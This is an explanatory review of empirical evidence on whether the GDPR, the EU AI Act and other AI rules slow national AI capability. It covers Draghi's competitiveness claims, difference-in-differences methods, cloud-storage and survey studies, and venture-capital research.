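# Do AI ethics and safety rules slow national AI capability? The empirical evidence

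## The claim, the rules and how their effects are measured

Researchers in the economics of regulation study whether rules on data protection, algorithmic accountability and AI safety slow a country's progress in artificial intelligence. Data protection law limits what organisations may do with information about people. Algorithmic accountability rules require the makers or users of automated decision systems to audit, assess, document or disclose them, and safety rules put duties on the developers of the most capable models. The European Union has a broad set of such rules, while the United States has no general federal law on privacy or on AI, so much of the research compares the two. The most frequently cited studies examine venture capital after the EU began to apply its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2018.

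### The claim and its opposite

The best-known statement of the claim is in a September 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy. Draghi counted around 100 laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the EU's member states. He objected that many EU laws are precautionary, meaning that they prescribe business practices in advance to avert harms that may never occur. Collison reprints the passage in *Draghi on Europe*.

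A year later, in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) said that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU firms compared with American ones, and that doubt about the lawful use of public web data was delaying the training of models. He also asked the EU to pause the part of its AI law that covers high-risk systems until it better understood the drawbacks. Regulation is only part of his case, and he spent more of the speech on energy prices, scattered state aid and the lack of money for growing firms. According to heise's *Draghi competition report*, the 2024 report said that EU companies received 6% of global funding for leading AI start-ups, against 61% for American and 17% for Chinese companies, and also blamed a small supply of new data scientists.

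Technology companies make the claim more bluntly. Elon Musk has said that the social network X restricts the data it uses for AI training in the EU because of the GDPR, and Meta and Apple have blamed EU rules in connection with the European release of new models and AI features. In July 2025 the heads of 40 European companies, including the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French model developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the AI law for two years, PYMNTS reported.

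In Washington, critics of AI regulation warn that the United States will lose its lead if it regulates. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 against "burdensome" state AI laws. Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, write that its tools include a task force to challenge state laws in court and a threat to withhold federal broadband money from states with onerous AI laws. They also sort the critics' evidence into studies of the GDPR, broad comparisons between Europe and America, and findings that small firms bear a heavier burden. All of this evidence relies on Europe, so a good deal of the American debate depends on how well European findings apply to the United States.

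Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, takes the opposite view and calls the choice between regulating technology and innovating a false one. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, reach a similar position and attribute the gap between the EU and the United States to the depth of capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding. They add that the popular claim rests largely on individual cases and anecdote.

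Some economists go further and argue that rules can help. Under the Porter hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter, a well-designed rule prompts firms to innovate, and the innovation offsets some or all of the cost of complying. Researchers have found some evidence that rules prompt innovation, but they still disagree about whether firms benefit overall. A more modest claim, from work on "directed technical change", is that a rule can change which technologies firms invest in without changing how much they invest. Carbon pricing, for instance, shifted patenting from combustion engines towards clean technology.

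Vinals Musquera and Brennen find no support in the literature for the view that regulation always suppresses innovation, or that it always promotes it. They see a more consistent pattern with regulatory uncertainty. Firms tend to postpone investment when they are unsure what a rule requires, when it will apply or how regulators will enforce it.

These positions conflict less than their advocates suggest. A rule can do real harm and still explain very little of the gap in AI capability between two countries, because other causes are much larger. Evidence that the GDPR cost some firms money therefore does not refute Bradford, and evidence that Europe's capital markets are shallow does not show that the GDPR was harmless.

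### What national AI capability means

National AI capability is what a country can do in AI. It depends on inputs (data, computing power, capital and skilled people), on outputs (models, patents, papers and firms) and on access to models made elsewhere. "AI sovereignty" is related but refers to a state's power to make its own decisions about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) divides it into infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent. A country that runs its hospitals and factories on American models has capability but little sovereignty.

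People who argue about competitiveness often fail to distinguish between making frontier models, building firms on AI, and having access to models made abroad. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, and few companies can afford to train one. Draghi's figures for 2024 give a rough indication of where frontier models are made. They count 40 large foundation models from the United States, 15 from China and 3 from the EU, but do not show how many of these were at the frontier.

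Firms can build products on AI without developing their own foundation models. A company that sells inspection software to car plants, for example, can rent its model from another company. Europe is fairly well placed to build such firms, since by Draghi's account its companies hold more than half of the global market in industrial automation. Yet only around 10% of European manufacturers used AI in 2024. The number of foundation models has no direct bearing on that figure.

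Access, finally, is whether and how soon people in a country can use foreign models. If an American developer withholds a model from the EU for six months, every European firm that would have built on it loses that time, while a European developer of rival models loses nothing and may gain customers. A strict rule on hiring software would also burden firms that build on AI, without affecting the training of frontier models.

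The choice of measure matters just as much within a single input, such as computing power. Stanford HAI counts 44 public or partly public AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia by 2025, slightly more than North America's 41 but far fewer than China's 85. However, private owners hold most of the world's large-scale AI computing power, and Europe's share of total capacity is roughly 5%, according to Vinals Musquera and Brennen.

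### The rules

The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and has applied it since May 2018. It covers personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person, and allows an organisation to use such data only on one of six legal grounds. The important grounds for AI are the person's consent and the organisation's own "legitimate interest", so long as the person's rights do not override it. Organisations must also use data only for stated purposes, keep no more than they need and answer requests for access or deletion. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. The law binds companies outside Europe if they serve people inside it, and the United Kingdom kept it in national law after leaving the EU, which makes it harder to find unregulated companies or countries for comparison.

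Lawyers have long disputed whether legitimate interest covers training a model on personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records that the member states agreed a negotiating position on reform on 21 October 2026. Under their text, developers could rely on legitimate interest to build and run AI systems without asking for consent. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that many developers already do so, and the change would give the practice a clear legal basis. In *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), the think tank CERRE says the idea would improve legal certainty, but it fears that other parts of the reform package could create new doubt. The reform is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

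The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The law's duties rise with risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* describes four risk levels. The highest covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides on credit, carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. Limited-risk systems have lighter transparency duties, and most AI falls into the lowest level. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

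| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement starts |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit (first planned for August 2026) |
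| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products (first planned for August 2027) |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The bodies that write the technical standards had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard relating to the high-risk rules. In the amending law, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union concedes that the late standards and slow preparation in the member states had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only bought time. Because the most contested duties in the AI Act bind nobody yet, a study of "the effect of the AI Act" can at most capture how firms behaved while they expected those duties.

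American rules come mainly from the states. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. A Texas law bans AI uses that incite harm, violate constitutional rights or discriminate against protected groups. Montana, by contrast, wrote a "right to compute" into law. In July 2025, the US Senate dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. An executive order that December directs federal agencies to act against state AI laws but does not itself repeal any.

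China regulates AI mostly when a company offers a service to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, the provider of a public generative AI service must train on lawfully obtained data and ensure that the output follows the state's content rules. If the service could sway public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. The measures don't cover research or internal company use. Since 2025 China has also required labels on AI-generated content. With the 2023 measures in force, Chinese developers still produced five times as many large models as the EU in 2024.

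### From rule to capability

For a rule to lower a country's AI capability, something like the following has to happen.

1. The rule makes some data unlawful to use, or dearer to collect and keep.
2. Complying takes money and staff time away from research and products. Much of this cost is fixed, so it weighs more on small firms, and uncertainty about the rule gives firms a further reason to wait.
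3. Investors expect lower returns and put in less, or invest in another country.
4. Fewer people found AI firms, more firms close, or founders move abroad.
5. The country produces fewer patents and papers, and fewer or weaker models.
6. Foreign developers release their models late or not at all.

The release of foreign models is somewhat separate from the state of a country's own AI industry. A developer in California can withhold a model from Europe regardless of what has happened to European investors, so a country can quickly lose access to foreign models even while its own firms thrive.

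An effect can shrink at each later step in the chain. Draghi cites a 20% rise in data costs. If data made up a tenth of an AI firm's spending, to take an illustrative figure, the firm's total costs would rise by 2%. How much investment that deters depends on the firm's profit margins, and how much capability the country loses depends on which projects are dropped. Losing one serious model developer could reduce capability more than losing twenty advertising start-ups. A large percentage early in the chain is therefore weak evidence of a large effect on national capability, and a study of venture deals cannot replace a study of models.

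An effect can also change sign along the way. Tomić and Dragičević list several ways this could happen: firms may drop low-value projects and concentrate on better ones, a durable rule may give them the confidence to invest, and common standards may open a larger market.

### Measuring the effect of a rule

Europe's AI sector would have changed with or without the GDPR, so a comparison of Europe before and after the law measures the law plus everything else. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unregulated group over the same period:

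$$\text{estimate} = (\text{EU}_{\text{after}} - \text{EU}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{US}_{\text{after}} - \text{US}_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose investment in AI firms stands at 100 in both the EU and the United States before a new EU rule (all numbers here are invented). Without the rule, both would have grown to 120. The rule lowers EU investment by 10, so the EU reaches 110 and the United States 120. Subtracting the US change from the EU change gives (110 − 100) − (120 − 100) = −10, which matches the rule's true effect. EU investment grew, but by less than it would have without the rule, so a rise in investment after the law does not refute the claim.

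The method assumes that the two regions would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can observe directly whether this assumption, called parallel trends, is true. Researchers usually check whether the regions moved together in the years before the rule. If they did, that supports the assumption but does not guarantee it. The method also assumes that the rule does not affect the United States, which is doubtful for the GDPR. The table shows how the estimate changes when an assumption fails. The true effect on the EU is −10 in every row.

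| What happens | EU before and after | US before and after | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule affects only the EU | 100, 110 | 100, 120 | −10 |
| US firms obey the rule too and lose 4 | 100, 110 | 100, 116 | −6 |
| The 10 that the EU loses moves to the US | 100, 110 | 100, 130 | −20 |
| An unrelated US boom adds 8 | 100, 110 | 100, 128 | −18 |
| EU investors react early and withhold 4 before the rule applies | 96, 110 | 100, 120 | −6 |

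The second row shows a spillover, an effect of the rule on the comparison group, which was meant to be unaffected. Many American companies have European customers and must follow the GDPR. Their losses lower the comparison group's results, so the harm to Europe looks smaller than it is.

When investment moves across the Atlantic, the formula instead overstates the EU's loss. Suppose an investor who would have backed a firm in Berlin backs one in Boston, so the EU falls by 10 and the United States rises by 10. The formula measures the effect on the EU minus the effect on the United States, which gives −20. That is double the harm to the EU, but it is exactly the change in the gap between the two regions, which is what "falling behind" describes. The exact doubling also depends on the two markets being the same size. If the American market were three times as large, the same 10 would raise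 it by only 3.3%, and an estimate in percentages would be −13.3.

A confounder is another cause that changes at the same time as a rule and can be mistaken for its effect, such as an unrelated boom. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, between the AI Act's proposal and its adoption, and private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. A naive comparison of the United States and the EU would count much of that surge as an effect of the Act. Confounders can also hide a law's negative effects. Tomić and Dragičević note that the AI Act arrived alongside the €43 billion Chips Act and about €15.3 billion of EU research funding, which may have this result. The GDPR had no such package, and they regard it as a cleaner test of regulation alone.

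The last row of the table shows anticipation. Companies knew the text of the GDPR two years before it applied. If investors pull back in that period, the "before" figure already includes part of the damage, and the estimate misses it. Moving the start date back to the law's adoption or proposal reduces this problem but lets more unrelated events affect the estimate.

Triple difference corrects for some confounders by adding a comparison within each region. Suppose the earlier American boom, which adds 8, lifts every industry equally, while the EU rule harms only industries that use a lot of data. The ordinary estimate is −18 for those industries and (120 − 100) − (128 − 100) = −8 for the others, which the rule doesn't affect. Subtracting the second from the first gives −10, the right answer. The correction fails if the boom is in AI alone, as has roughly been the case since 2022, because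 the boom then doesn't affect the other industries.

Synthetic control compares the EU with a weighted average of several countries instead of with the United States alone. A researcher might find that an average weighted 50% to the United States, 30% to Japan and 20% to Canada tracked the EU closely before the rule, and then use that average as the comparison afterwards. The average can match the EU's past better than any single country could. But it still reflects problems with the countries in it, in proportion to their weights, so half the effect of an American boom would show up in this comparison.

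A placebo test checks whether a method finds effects where none can exist. The researcher repeats the whole calculation as if the rule had begun in an earlier year, or as if a country without the rule, such as Japan, had adopted it. Doing this for 20 comparison countries gives 20 placebo results to compare with the real one. If the rule had no effect, the real result would still be the largest of the 21 by chance about once in 21 times, or 5%. With only a few comparison countries, the test cannot provide evidence that strong, however large the effect is.

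The same scarcity affects difference-in-differences, though less visibly. The GDPR took effect once, in one bloc, so even a study of tens of thousands of investment deals observes only one instance of it. Any shock that hit all European deals together in 2018 is also a single event, so margins of error that treat each deal as independent will be too small.

Even a well-designed study can measure only recorded outcomes. Vinals Musquera and Brennen warn that research spending may include the cost of compliance, in which case a burdensome rule would show up as extra innovation. Patent counts vary by industry for reasons unrelated to how inventive the firms are. Surveys of start-ups mainly reach those that survived, so a rule that closed the weakest firms could make the sample look healthier.

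## Data protection law and the data that firms can use

The GDPR directly affects the data that firms can use, which is the first link between rules and AI capability. It allows firms to train AI on personal data but sets conditions on everything they do with that data. A firm that cannot meet those conditions has to do without the data.

### How the GDPR restricts an AI developer

Suppose a company that handles customer support for online shops has kept ten million emails from shoppers, which it collected to deal with complaints. It now wants to train a language model on them and sell the result as a chatbot.

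The company first needs a legal basis for training on customers' emails. Few shoppers would answer a request for consent, so the company would probably rely on legitimate interest, though lawyers still dispute how far that basis covers AI training. Emails that mention an illness are harder to use, because Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter conditions for health data. Running the finished chatbot also requires a legal basis, but that is usually easier to find, because a shopper who writes in about a missing parcel expects the shop to read the message.

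The next rule is purpose limitation. Handling complaints and building a product for sale are different purposes, so the company must show that they are compatible or find new legal grounds for the second. The rule mostly affects training, which tends to reuse data collected for a different reason. It matters again once the chatbot is running if the company wants to train the next version on the conversations.

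Under the principle of data minimisation, the company may keep only the personal details its purpose requires. It can remove names and addresses, and if it makes the emails fully anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to them. But anonymising text is laborious and can remove information the model would have learned from. For a live chatbot, the principle mostly limits what the company logs and how long it keeps the logs.

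Shoppers can also object to the processing or ask the company to erase their data. The company can delete their emails before training, but afterwards the model may have memorised parts of them, and removing one person's data from a trained model is much harder than deleting a file. The same rights cover the conversations stored when the chatbot is in use. Article 22, which concerns only use, generally bars companies from letting software alone make decisions that seriously affect a person, such as rejecting a loan application.

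A company that trains or uses a model must record what data it processes and why, assess the risks in advance where they are high, and be able to prove that it complies. Martin and von Grafenstein (2026) point out in *Innovation and the GDPR* that this generally takes a data-governance system, usually a set of partly automated tools that link each piece of data to its legal basis and purpose. A company that rents a finished model avoids most of the work on training data, though it remains responsible for the customer data it puts in. The restrictions therefore most affect firms that train models themselves, some of which have blamed the rules for late releases in Europe.

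Many of the GDPR's principles were already in a 1995 EU directive. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, its main additions were far larger fines and a broader duty to match safeguards to risk. Studies that compare the years before and after 2018 therefore measure the effect of what the GDPR added, not the whole effect of data protection law.

The law also states principles instead of listing what firms may do, so firms have to work out the details. Martin and von Grafenstein describe economists at a major European public institution who feared accidentally collecting personal data from product reviews. They therefore accepted limits on collecting prices from the web, which somewhat reduced the quality of their data.

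### Cloud storage and the cost of data

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest measurement of how firms responded to the GDPR, using billing records from a large cloud-computing provider. It compares about 16,000 firms in the EU, including the United Kingdom, with about 16,000 in the United States between July 2015 and March 2020. The sample includes only firms that used data centres on one side of the Atlantic, so that the GDPR would not reach the American group. The paper uses difference-in-differences to compare firms in the same industry with similar earlier cloud use.

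EU and American firms had followed similar trends before the GDPR applied. Relative to the American firms, EU firms stored 13% less data in the first year afterwards and 26% less in the second. They also used 8% less computing in the first year and 15% less in the second. These figures are differences in logarithms. In ordinary percentages, the second-year falls are about 23% for data and 14% for computing. European firms may not have deleted any data. Demand for cloud services in Europe quadrupled between 2018 and 2022, as Martin and von Grafenstein note, but American demand grew faster.

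Less storage is not itself a cost, so Demirer and colleagues built a model to estimate one. In it, a firm combines computing $C$ and data $D$ into an input they call information:

$$I = \left(\omega C^{\rho} + \alpha D^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The terms $\omega$ and $\alpha$ are weights. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, describes how readily a firm replaces data with computing when data becomes dearer. The estimates run from 0.32 in manufacturing to 0.44 in software, which is low: firms cannot easily make up for missing data with more computing. A firm that keeps its costs as low as possible will then choose a ratio of data to computing that depends on their prices:

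$$\frac{D}{C} \propto \left(\frac{p_D}{p_C}\right)^{-\sigma}$$

With $\sigma$ at 0.4, a 22% rise in the cost of data lowers this ratio by about 8%. The researchers worked backwards from the change in the ratio after the GDPR. They removed the part that cloud prices could explain and attributed the rest to a hidden cost of storing data under the law, which averaged 22%. An earlier version of the study put it at 20%, the figure Draghi gave in Brussels.

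| Industry | Data stored, second year | Computing used, second year | Cost of data | Variable production cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | −25% | −15% | +28% | +0.6% |
| Services | −18% | −10% | +20% | +0.2% |
| Manufacturing | −40% | −32% | +15% | +0.1% |

The rise in total costs is tiny because data makes up only 23% of what firms spend on data and computing together, and those two are a small part of most firms' budgets. Even so, it adds up to €18.1 billion a year across the EU firms in these industries. The estimate leaves out multinationals, fixed costs such as the salary of a data protection officer, and any products that firms never built. It is also of little use for judging costs at firms that train AI models, which spend a much larger share of their money on data and computing. The average rise of 3.9% in the combined cost of data and computing is more relevant to them.

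Martin and von Grafenstein reject the study as evidence that the GDPR slowed the use of data. The law covers every kind of processing, including computation, so they see no reason why it would make storage more expensive relative to computing. Without that assumption, the ratio of the two can't be used to infer the cost of data. They also find it implausible that the law would make manufacturers cut back the most, since manufacturers hold less personal data than software or service firms. They suspect that the AI boom explains the results instead, because AI uses a lot of cloud capacity and American investment in it more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while Europe's stagnated.

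Their objection to the cost estimate is strong, but the AI boom explains the gap in storage less convincingly. It would probably affect computing more than storage, and software firms more than manufacturers, but Demirer and colleagues found the reverse in both cases. They also found similar results for start-ups and for firms that used no other cloud provider, so European customers probably hadn't just moved their data elsewhere. Storage fell by a further 6 percentage points in countries with stricter regulators, but that difference is within the margin of error. The GDPR probably slowed the growth of stored data in Europe. The 22% figure is much less certain, and politicians who quote it rarely add that the estimated rise in total costs in the same study is below 1%.

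### Start-ups and data of their own

AI start-ups have more to lose from data protection law than the average cloud customer. Bessen, Impink and colleagues surveyed commercial AI start-ups for *GDPR and the Importance of Data to AI Startups* (2020) and found that training data and frequent updates mattered most to those using neural networks or ensemble methods, which combine several models. Start-ups with customers in Europe were significantly more likely to have created a post for GDPR matters or moved resources to deal with the law. This is evidence that the GDPR took up staff time and money, but it does not show that the start-ups' products suffered.

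*The Role of Data for AI Startup Growth* (2021), a companion paper by the same researchers, examines the value of data and appears to draw on the same survey. The researchers contacted 2,517 start-ups and received 325 replies (13%). Among respondents, 56% trained their models on data that they had collected and held themselves, and 79% used data from customers. The start-ups with their own data later raised more venture capital, even after the researchers controlled for age, location and earlier funding. This may be because investors valued the data, or because well-run start-ups are good at both collecting data and raising money, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

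If a firm's own data is valuable, a law that restricts trade in data should favour firms that already have many customers. Canayaz, Kantorovitch and Mihet found this pattern in California, whose privacy law restricts such trade. As Martin and von Grafenstein report, makers of voice-controlled AI products that had large stores of data gained more in customer satisfaction and financial performance after the law passed than those with less.

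The GDPR's consent requirement also seems to favor established firms over new ones. When one well-known company had to ask its customers for consent again, the share who agreed to some data collection rose from 57% to 72%, but only 3.5% agreed to let it share their data with third parties. New firms that have no customers yet depend most on shared data.

On European news sites, the average number of third-party cookies (small files that let outside companies follow a visitor) fell from about 87 to 32 in May 2018, then rose to 58. Martin and von Grafenstein attribute part of the rise to regulators who tolerated consent forms of doubtful legality.

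Data protection law may have restricted the use of medical data more, but the evidence consists mostly of individual cases. Staff at a large German university hospital wanted to share their datasets but shared very few because compliance was so complex. In Finland, research using medical registries declined after a 2020 national law on the reuse of health data, but not after the GDPR.

### Two surveys of German firms

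Most of the survey evidence comes from Germany, where two organisations have reported very different numbers. Bitkom is the trade association of the country's digital industry, and ZEW is an economic research institute in Mannheim. According to Bitkom's *Ten Years of GDPR* (2026), 69% of firms agreed in 2025 that data protection makes it difficult to train AI models on enough data, up from 42% in 2023. In ZEW's *Six Years of GDPR* (2024), only 18% of firms in the information economy reported that the GDPR had made it difficult or impossible to adopt new technologies such as AI. (Martin and von Grafenstein give ZEW's figure as 24%, which does not match ZEW's own report.)

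Bitkom asked firms for their opinions about AI in general, while ZEW asked about their own experience. A firm that has never trained a model could still agree in the Bitkom survey that training one is difficult.

Bitkom's question about projects that firms abandoned or never started in the previous 12 months because of data protection is a better match. Since 2020, between 31% and 36% of firms have named the use of AI. More have named the creation of data pools (large shared collections of data), with 41% doing so in 2020 and 59% in the latest figures.

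Firm size accounts for much of the remaining gap between Bitkom's figure of a third and ZEW's 18%. Bitkom surveys firms with at least 20 employees. ZEW includes firms with as few as five, according to its *Optimismus in der Informationswirtschaft* (2024), so its sample contains many small firms that may never have considered an AI project. Among ZEW's firms with 100 or more employees, the share is 30%, close to Bitkom's.

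Other differences are harder to weigh. Bitkom surveys firms by telephone and ZEW in writing, and people may agree with a statement more readily in conversation. Bitkom also counts projects that firms dropped out of uncertainty, even if no specific rule prevented them. In an earlier Bitkom survey, 76% of firms said that specific requirements had caused projects to fail, and 86% had stopped projects because the requirements were unclear. The choice of industries should instead raise ZEW's figure relative to Bitkom's. Bitkom covers the whole economy, while ZEW's 18% refers to technology, media and professional services firms, which presumably run into the GDPR more often.

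Bitkom also has an interest in the result. It released its 2025 figures under the headline *Breite Mehrheit fordert Nachbesserung der DS-GVO* (2025), or "broad majority demands changes to the GDPR". That does not make the figures wrong, but the series contains at least one odd jump. Martin and von Grafenstein report that when Bitkom first asked about failed projects in 2019, 14% of firms reported any. In every survey since 2020, at least 56% have. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest that the law's effects took time to appear. A July 2020 court ruling that complicated data transfers to the United States may have contributed, but a change in the question could also produce such a jump.

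Many of the firms that complain about data protection also see benefits in it. In 2025, 59% of Bitkom's respondents considered European data protection rules an advantage for AI development in Germany and Europe, and 58% said the rules create legal certainty for AI developers. In ZEW's survey, 41% of firms had reviewed and improved their processes because of the GDPR, although only 6% thought it had helped their business. Neither organisation measured the value of the abandoned projects, some of which might have become important products while others would have failed anyway.

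### Fewer new inventions, more improvements

Sales figures give a better idea of the size of the loss. *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) uses yearly survey data on 6,190 German firms from 2011 to 2020. The GDPR applies to all of these firms, leaving no unregulated group for comparison, so the study compares firms that said data protection had affected their innovation, about 36% of the sample, with similar firms that said it had not. Nearly all the firms that reported an effect described it as negative.

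After the GDPR began to apply, the affected firms' share of sales from products new to the market fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the other firms. Their share from products new only to the firm, which the researchers call incremental innovation, rose by 1.8 points. Total sales from new products did not change significantly. The 0.9-point fall is substantial because the affected firms earned only 2.0% of their sales from products new to the market in 2018–2020. Some accounts give these figures as percentages rather than percentage points, which makes the fall look trivial.

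The share from products new to the market fell most among firms under 16 years old, by 3.0 points. It fell by 1.6 points among firms with fewer than 20 employees and did not change significantly among firms with 100 or more.

Blind and colleagues think the GDPR forced firms to reorganise their data more thoroughly than they otherwise would have, and that this revealed ways to improve existing products. This explanation resembles the Porter hypothesis, except that complying also used up resources that might have gone into entirely new products. In a separate ZEW survey that they cite, 36% of firms in data-heavy industries said reviewing their data had improved their IT routines.

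Martin and von Grafenstein view the improvements less favorably. They suggest that firms may have changed their products only to comply with the law and then reported the changed versions as innovations, even though customers gained nothing they would pay extra for. This would explain why some firms called data protection an obstacle even though their incremental sales also rose, by 1.6 points. But the survey counts a product as an innovation only if it differs significantly from what the firm sold before, and a new consent form is unlikely to qualify.

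Both readings assume that the GDPR caused the shift, which is not certain. Firms reported for themselves whether data protection had affected them, and those that reported an effect made more use of AI and large-scale data analysis than the others. Anything else that affected digital firms after 2018, such as the pandemic, could therefore have contributed to the shift. However, the researchers found that the two groups had followed the same trend before 2018, and a placebo test with an invented start date in 2014 showed no effect. The shift is worth taking seriously, but it covers new products of every kind, from software to machinery, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

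### Large banks that gained from the GDPR

The best evidence of a benefit to AI comes from American finance. Cao and Kretschmer (2026), in *Regulation as opportunity*, studied lenders and payment networks among the 500 largest US companies. Those with higher market shares in Europe, and so more exposure to the GDPR, saw larger increases in revenue and operating income after the law was introduced. Five years later, they had more standardised data, had invested more in machine learning, and had produced more AI innovations that raised revenue, but not more that cut costs.

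Large old companies often store customer data in dozens of incompatible systems. Merging them is expensive and disruptive, so managers put it off. But a company has to know where all of a customer's data is to answer that customer's request for access or deletion. Cao and Kretschmer suggest that the GDPR pushed these companies into a reorganisation they needed for AI anyway.

The argument is plausible, but Martin and von Grafenstein point out that the sample contains only 11 companies. A bank that succeeds in Europe may also be better managed than its rivals, and good managers might have invested in AI without any new law. The companies also had the unusual advantage of being able to tidy up their data to satisfy European regulators and then use it under looser American rules. A German start-up has no old systems to merge and cannot use its data under looser rules elsewhere.

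### The verdict of the 2026 review

Martin and von Grafenstein conclude in their review that the GDPR has on balance had a significant negative effect on innovation in Europe, and that it slows both the development and the use of AI. They had not expected to find much harm. The review's working title was "Much Ado about Little?", and they changed "little" to "quite a lot" after reading the evidence. Besides the surveys, they cite a small shift in European AI patents towards methods that need less data. The benefits they found went largely to American companies, which dominate the market for compliance software that the GDPR created.

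"Quite a lot" fairly describes how many firms report harm, but it fits the measured effects less well, since the review itself describes most of them as small. The review raises the concern that small losses could build up over the years. It also gives particular weight to the Bitkom series, the evidence most likely to be affected by question wording and the sponsor's interests.

Martin and von Grafenstein also disagree about the cause. Martin, a political scientist, thinks the law itself is too strict and wants fewer limits on collecting, using and sharing data. Von Grafenstein, a legal scholar, argues that the law already permits much of what firms think it forbids, and he blames legal uncertainty and an "extraordinarily risk-averse" compliance culture in Germany. If he is right, the German surveys overstate the harm in the rest of the EU, and clearer guidance could remove some of that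 harm without weakening anyone's rights. Most of the measurements in the review cover 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT's release led ordinary firms to consider using their old emails as training data.

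## Venture capital after data protection law

The GDPR can also affect AI firms through their investors. Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies, most of which fail, so the funds depend on the few that grow very large. An investor who doubts that a start-up can lawfully use its data has a reason to offer less money or invest elsewhere. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman tried to measure this effect in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (*Marketing Science*, 2021), which remains the best-known study on the subject.

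### A quarter fewer deals

Jia, Jin and Wagman took their data on deals from Crunchbase and VentureXpert, two commercial databases of start-up funding. The data run from January 2014 to April 2019, covering more than two years before the EU adopted the GDPR, the two years until it applied, and almost a year afterwards. Once the law applied, the number of monthly deals in EU ventures fell by 26.1% relative to American ones, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by INFORMS, the journal's publisher.

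The fall was larger where the GDPR should matter most. It was about 31% among ventures that rely heavily on data, 30.3% among those up to three years old and 34% among early-stage deals. Start-ups that sell to consumers lost more deals than those that sell to other businesses. Their deals began to fall after the EU adopted the law in 2016, while deals for business-facing start-ups did not fall until May 2018.

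*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (2021) repeats the comparison with a group of other countries, including Canada, China, Israel and Japan, and reports a similarly large fall. This is a useful check because an investment boom confined to the United States would also have opened a gap between European and American ventures, but could not have opened one between Europe and these other countries.

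The breakdown by type of venture is weaker evidence that the GDPR caused the decline than it first appears. If data-related ventures lost 31% of their deals and the average loss was 26.1%, ventures that use little data must have lost many too. The GDPR could have caused those losses, since it applies to nearly every company, but a general loss of confidence in Europe in 2018 would have produced much the same result.

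AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* reported that European start-ups working on privacy and data security closed 50% more deals per month after the EU announced the GDPR, and that their American counterparts gained less. This niche is small, however, and its growth did not make up for the losses elsewhere.

### How the loss became a half

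The claim that European venture investment halved predates the 2021 article and goes back to a November 2018 draft, which had only four months of data from after the GDPR took effect. In that draft, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) used Crunchbase deals from July 2017 to September 2018 and estimated that EU ventures closed 17.6% fewer deals and raised 39.6% less money per deal, relative to American ventures.

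The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, multiplied the two figures and announced that venture capital invested in EU technology firms had fallen by "more than 50 percent". If there are 18% fewer deals and each is 40% smaller, then 0.82 × 0.60, or 49%, of the money remains. MoneyWeek's *Why GDPR is an own goal for the EU* made the simpler mistake of presenting the fall in money per deal as a fall of almost 40% in the total that firms raised.

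ITIF's calculation has a small error and a large one. The small error is that it treats 39.6% as an ordinary percentage fall, when the figure is a difference in logarithms and equals a fall of 33%. With that correction, the calculation gives a 45% fall in the money invested.

The large error is that the per-deal figure describes a typical deal, while the total depends on a few very large ones. In the draft's sample, the average EU deal was worth $22.3 million, but the median was only $1.4 million. If most rounds shrank by a third and the largest stayed the same, the total would barely change. For ventures up to three years old, the draft gives a loss of $1.59 billion when the two falls are multiplied and $1.22 billion when the total is estimated directly.

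For ventures of all ages, the draft has three direct estimates of the fall in the total, ranging from about 15% to about 37%, all below half. One regression gave a fall of 26.5%. Another gave a loss of $3.38 million per country, sector and week, after the researchers capped the largest weekly totals to limit their influence. That is about 15% of the $23.18 million average quoted in MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. Without the cap, the loss was $13.9 million, or about 37% of the EU average. Any estimate in dollars evidently depends on how researchers treat a handful of huge rounds.

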